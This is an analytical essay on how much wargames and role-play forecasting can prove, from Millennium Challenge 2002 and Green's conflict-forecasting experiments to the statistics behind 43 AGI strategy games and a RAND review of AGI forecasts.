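*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko 2015) describes what was then the most expensive American wargame ever held. It cost $250 million, involved 13,500 service members and lasted about three weeks in the summer of 2002. The Pentagon wanted to test new ways of fighting that relied on advanced sensors and fast decisions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran.

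The American side opened with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles launched from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. His strike overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

General Buck Kernan, who ran the exercise, had the controllers refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The controllers later forbade Van Riper's side to fire on American transport aircraft and told it to leave its air defences in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command after six days, and the Americans went on to win. Officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 main concepts. The command's own report, which the public did not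 see for years, said that the controllers had restricted the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted".

Refloating the ships was defensible, because stopping on the first day would have wasted the rest of the exercise. But treating what followed as a test was a mistake, because the aircraft's safe arrival is no evidence that the landing plan works if the enemy isn't allowed to shoot them down. The same command had done something similar the year before, when controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas.

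The popular version, in which a clever general proved that the navy was helpless, is also exaggerated. Faults in the simulation had placed American ships unrealistically close to the enemy's weapons and weakened some of their defences. The sinking was a good reason to study massed attacks by missiles and small boats, but it happened in a single run, so it could not show how often they would succeed. When the United States invaded Iraq the following year, it lost no ships to such an attack.

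The exercise still taught some of its participants a lot. B. B. Bell, the defeated American commander, became a strong supporter of red teams, which look for weaknesses by thinking like an opponent. He estimates that he set up at least 20. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) call the exercise a "poster child for how not to design or run a wargame". Anderson had served on Van Riper's team.

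### Students against game theorists

These two cases are memorable, which makes them a poor guide to how often games are right. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) made a more systematic comparison, using six real conflicts. Green wrote or collected a short description of each conflict and listed three to six decisions that might have ended it, including the one the parties had actually reached.

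Green compared three ways of predicting the outcome of a dispute. Game theorists read material about the dispute and made a forecast, using whatever approach they liked. Other people, mostly students, read the same material and used their own judgement. Role-players, also mostly students, each took the part of one person in the dispute, met the others and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green combined new results with earlier ones from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.

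| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company considers a harmful product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
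| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came largely from the drug company conflict, the only one in which one side, the consumers, took no part in the discussion. *Role Play Works*, a paper on the same line of research, leaves that conflict out. For the other five, it gives an average accuracy of 28% for game theorists and 27% for students' unaided judgement, with role-play still far ahead. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the comparison to eight conflicts. Role-play was right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using their own judgement.

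Role-play may do better than a lone forecaster because each player has to deal with only one person's interests, and the other players supply the replies. A lone forecaster has to imagine every reply to every offer. Green also describes a New Zealand electricity company whose managers role-played their competitors in a new market. The result was so far from what they believed that they ignored it. One of them said afterwards that it had "already foretold the future".

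### How far to trust these experiments

Green's study compares game theorists' predictions with those of unaided judges and role-playing students, so it does not test game theory directly. Only 21 of the 558 people on the original mailing list sent usable answers, and some of those who declined said that the theory was not meant for predicting real behaviour. Students rated how far each answer applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. A specialist with a week and a full model might do better. The unaided judges had no special knowledge of the disputes, so the results do not show that role-playing students would beat a government's China analysts.

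In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argues that the design helped the game theorists, so their advantage over unaided judgement may not be real and role-play's lead is probably larger than Green found. But Armstrong is hardly neutral, since four of the six conflicts and much of the data came from his own research. Green replied to other commentators in the same journal and maintained that role-play was still the method to prefer.

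The number of conflicts worries me less than it would if the gaps were small, but it does matter.

Green's tests count every forecast separately and find a difference far too large to be luck. But forecasts of the same conflict share the same description and list of answers. If each conflict counts once, role-play beat the game theorists in five out of six, which would happen by luck about 11% of the time if the methods were equally good. It beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time.

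Green's role-players had a description of a real dispute, a short list of possible endings and about an hour to reach a decision. Nobody had to rule on the effects of their moves. A game about AGI has to invent the technology, and it usually covers years of moves, with a facilitator deciding such things as whether a cyberattack worked. The experiments therefore give some support to role-playing a single negotiation, such as one over whether an ally would join new chip controls, but much less to a game's account of how the whole race would end.

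### Evidence or only ideas?

The argument about what games can prove is much older than AGI. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in drafts they circulated within RAND in 1964. In 1991, Levine thought the issues were still relevant and republished the exchange as RAND's *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

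Levine accepted that a game might suggest a hypothesis, but worried that biases in how the game was played could make even the hypothesis unsound. The greater danger, in Levine's view, was that people would treat the result as evidence when it had no such value. If a report could be read as stating a confirmed policy conclusion, Levine expected some readers to read it that way.

Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied that games can do something analysis cannot, because an opponent can think of things that would never occur to an analyst, however clever. Two separate teams can also misread each other's signals, as governments do, whereas one analyst playing both sides of a crisis knows what every signal means.

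Schelling makes a convincing case for playing games, but it does not resolve Levine's main worry. A surprising move shows that the planners had missed something, but a real opponent might not make that move. The two could have tested part of their disagreement by asking a panel of experts to list every plausible move before a game, then counting the important moves made in the game that were missing from the list. If there were hardly any, a cheaper discussion would have done just as well.

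Green's results count against the strictest version of Levine's view, because role-play gave some information about what real people had decided. But they also support it in one way, because Green knew the real decisions and could count the mistakes, and no one can do that for a crisis game about an event that has not happened. Averch and Lavin (1964) made an early attempt to close this gap in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, which compared decisions and escalation in three RAND games with those in real crises.

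Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, experienced American wargame designers, defended gaming on different grounds in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011). They argued that living through a story in which their own decisions have consequences changes players more than reading or hearing the same story would. They also warned that players may absorb the lessons of a bad game as deeply as those of a good one. Their argument explains why Sigma affected McCone and Ball so strongly, but how strongly a player feels a lesson is not evidence that it is true.

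### Why an imagined future seems more likely

Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more probable. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People became more likely to expect the result they had imagined, although the exercise gave them no news about the campaign.

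Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but this depends on how easy the event is to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students imagined catching a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, they thought they were less likely to. Games about AI may therefore make a robot attack on Los Angeles seem too likely compared with a slow loss of human influence over institutions, which is harder to picture.

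Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone. The invasion made the story more believable by giving a reason for the break.

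Every extra event in a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from those before it, the complete story has a chance of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A reader who finds each step convincing may easily come away thinking that the ending is very likely.

Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, found a related error in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they raised the probability of one outcome after another without lowering the rest enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than those with one big idea, made this mistake more because they could see how each scenario might come true.

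Suppose officials play four games with different endings and give those endings probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. The total is 130%, so at least one figure is too high. Dividing each by 1.3 gives 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. These add up to 100%, but they are still wrong if the games left out the most likely future. It is better to ask the officials for all the probabilities together, with an extra line for "none of these".

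Taking on a role can also change what people believe. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Their estimates depended on whether they expected to represent the complainant or the defendant, and each group read the evidence in its own favour. Playing a national security adviser for an afternoon may similarly bias how someone judges threats.

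This doesn't prove that players end up with worse beliefs. Someone who had never thought about an AI-enabled attack may have started with too low an estimate of its probability, and imagining one could bring that estimate closer to the truth. But the estimate would probably have risen even if it hadn't been too low, so a player's greater worry after a game is weak evidence that the danger is greater.

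### What zero out of 43 means

Repeating a game may not solve these problems, because the number of runs can mislead too. The facilitators of the 43 Intelligence Rising games recalled no team that delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. This would be unsurprising if each team's chance of delaying were tiny, so it is more useful to ask how large that chance could be and still plausibly produce no cases.

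If p is the chance that a delay occurs in one game, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing none in 43 is (1 − p)⁴³. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 7%

The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 7%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one delay more than 95% of the time.

But the same three people facilitated all the games. If one of them describes the risks in a way that makes delay seem pointless, all of that person's games will lean the same way. The usual correction is

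effective number = number of runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per facilitator and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same facilitator. At ρ = 0, runs with the same facilitator are no more alike than any others. At ρ = 1, they all come out the same. If the three shared the games equally, m is about 14.3.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of games | Upper bound on the rate of delay |
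|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the games provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the record would be consistent with delays in more than a quarter of games. The 0.3 is only illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation, and it can't be estimated from this result because every game came out the same. The facilitators could get a rough estimate from an outcome that did vary, such as how often each facilitator's games ended in war.

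Even the 29% may be too low, because the calculation treats the three facilitators as independent. They helped design the same game and had discussed its lessons for years. More runs by the same people would not remove any bias they share, just as more runs of a single language model do not remove that model's bias.

All of these figures put bounds on how often similar teams would delay in this game, with the same rules and facilitators and a last turn approaching. A real government could delay much more often, or never, and the figures would still be correct.

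### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Forecasts can depend on one another in the same way. In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues regard this agreement between independent methods as a strong signal.

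But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Researchers who answer surveys may have read the computing models, and people who bet on prediction markets may have read both the surveys and the models. Expert opinion has shifted, but three methods that draw on the same discussions provide less evidence than three independent methods would.

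The record of AI forecasts is not reassuring. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters may do well on questions that are settled within a year and still do badly at predicting AGI. Forecasts can also change what happens. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry organised itself to meet.

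Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, as defence planners use scenarios. This is sensible when nobody can defend a precise probability. Although its title includes "scenario analysis", the review concentrates on quantitative methods and covers scenarios and games only briefly. It does not report how often past scenarios came true or whether they improved decisions, so it is not evidence that RAND's own exercises do either.

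Language models from three companies wrote most of RAND's review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. They found and corrected invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that these errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots.

The most useful proposals in the review by Sarma and colleagues are to develop rival models with different structures and to hold forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build up a record. Game designers could build up a record too. Before a summit or a vote on export controls, they could run ten role-plays with different groups, publish the results in sealed form and open them after the real decision. After doing this for 20 decisions, they would know much more about how far to trust their games.

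### Checks for a reader

Someone who reads a report on an AGI game usually cannot rerun it, but can still check how the designers reached their result.

A game's report should include the rules, the briefing and the reasons for important rulings, including any changes during play. In Millennium Challenge, the order not to shoot at transport aircraft mattered more than anything the American commanders did, so a reader who saw only the final result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the landing.

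Designers should write down their questions before the first run, along with the results that would count against their expectations. Otherwise they can search the notes for whatever stands out. If they look for 20 unrelated patterns and each has a 5% chance of appearing by luck, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The word "validated" means very little if no result would have led the Pentagon to report that one of its 11 concepts had failed.

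A result is more convincing when designers with different views reach it independently. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes different political-military games run by RAND's mathematicians and social scientists in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to use nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A government that had seen only one set of games could have mistaken one department's habits for the logic of nuclear war.

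The designers should also reverse the most important assumption. In a game about AGI, this will often be that the first country to build it gains lasting power. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game built so that researchers could change key variables and replay it.

Players should vary in nationality, profession and opinions about AI. If only Americans play China, the game is evidence of what Americans expect China to do. The report on a game should say who played in each run. Senior officials are not always necessary. In Green's steel-company conflict, groups with students chosen to suit the leading roles predicted the outcome correctly in five out of eight role-plays, and the other groups did so in five out of nine. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and a pay dispute or an investment decision may require less specialist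 knowledge than Chinese politics.

The conclusion should claim no more than the design allows. Forty-three games cannot support the forecast that governments will not delay AGI for safety reasons. A more defensible conclusion is that three facilitators recalled no team that delayed deployment in 43 games they had helped design. This wording lets readers see where the result came from and what might have produced it.
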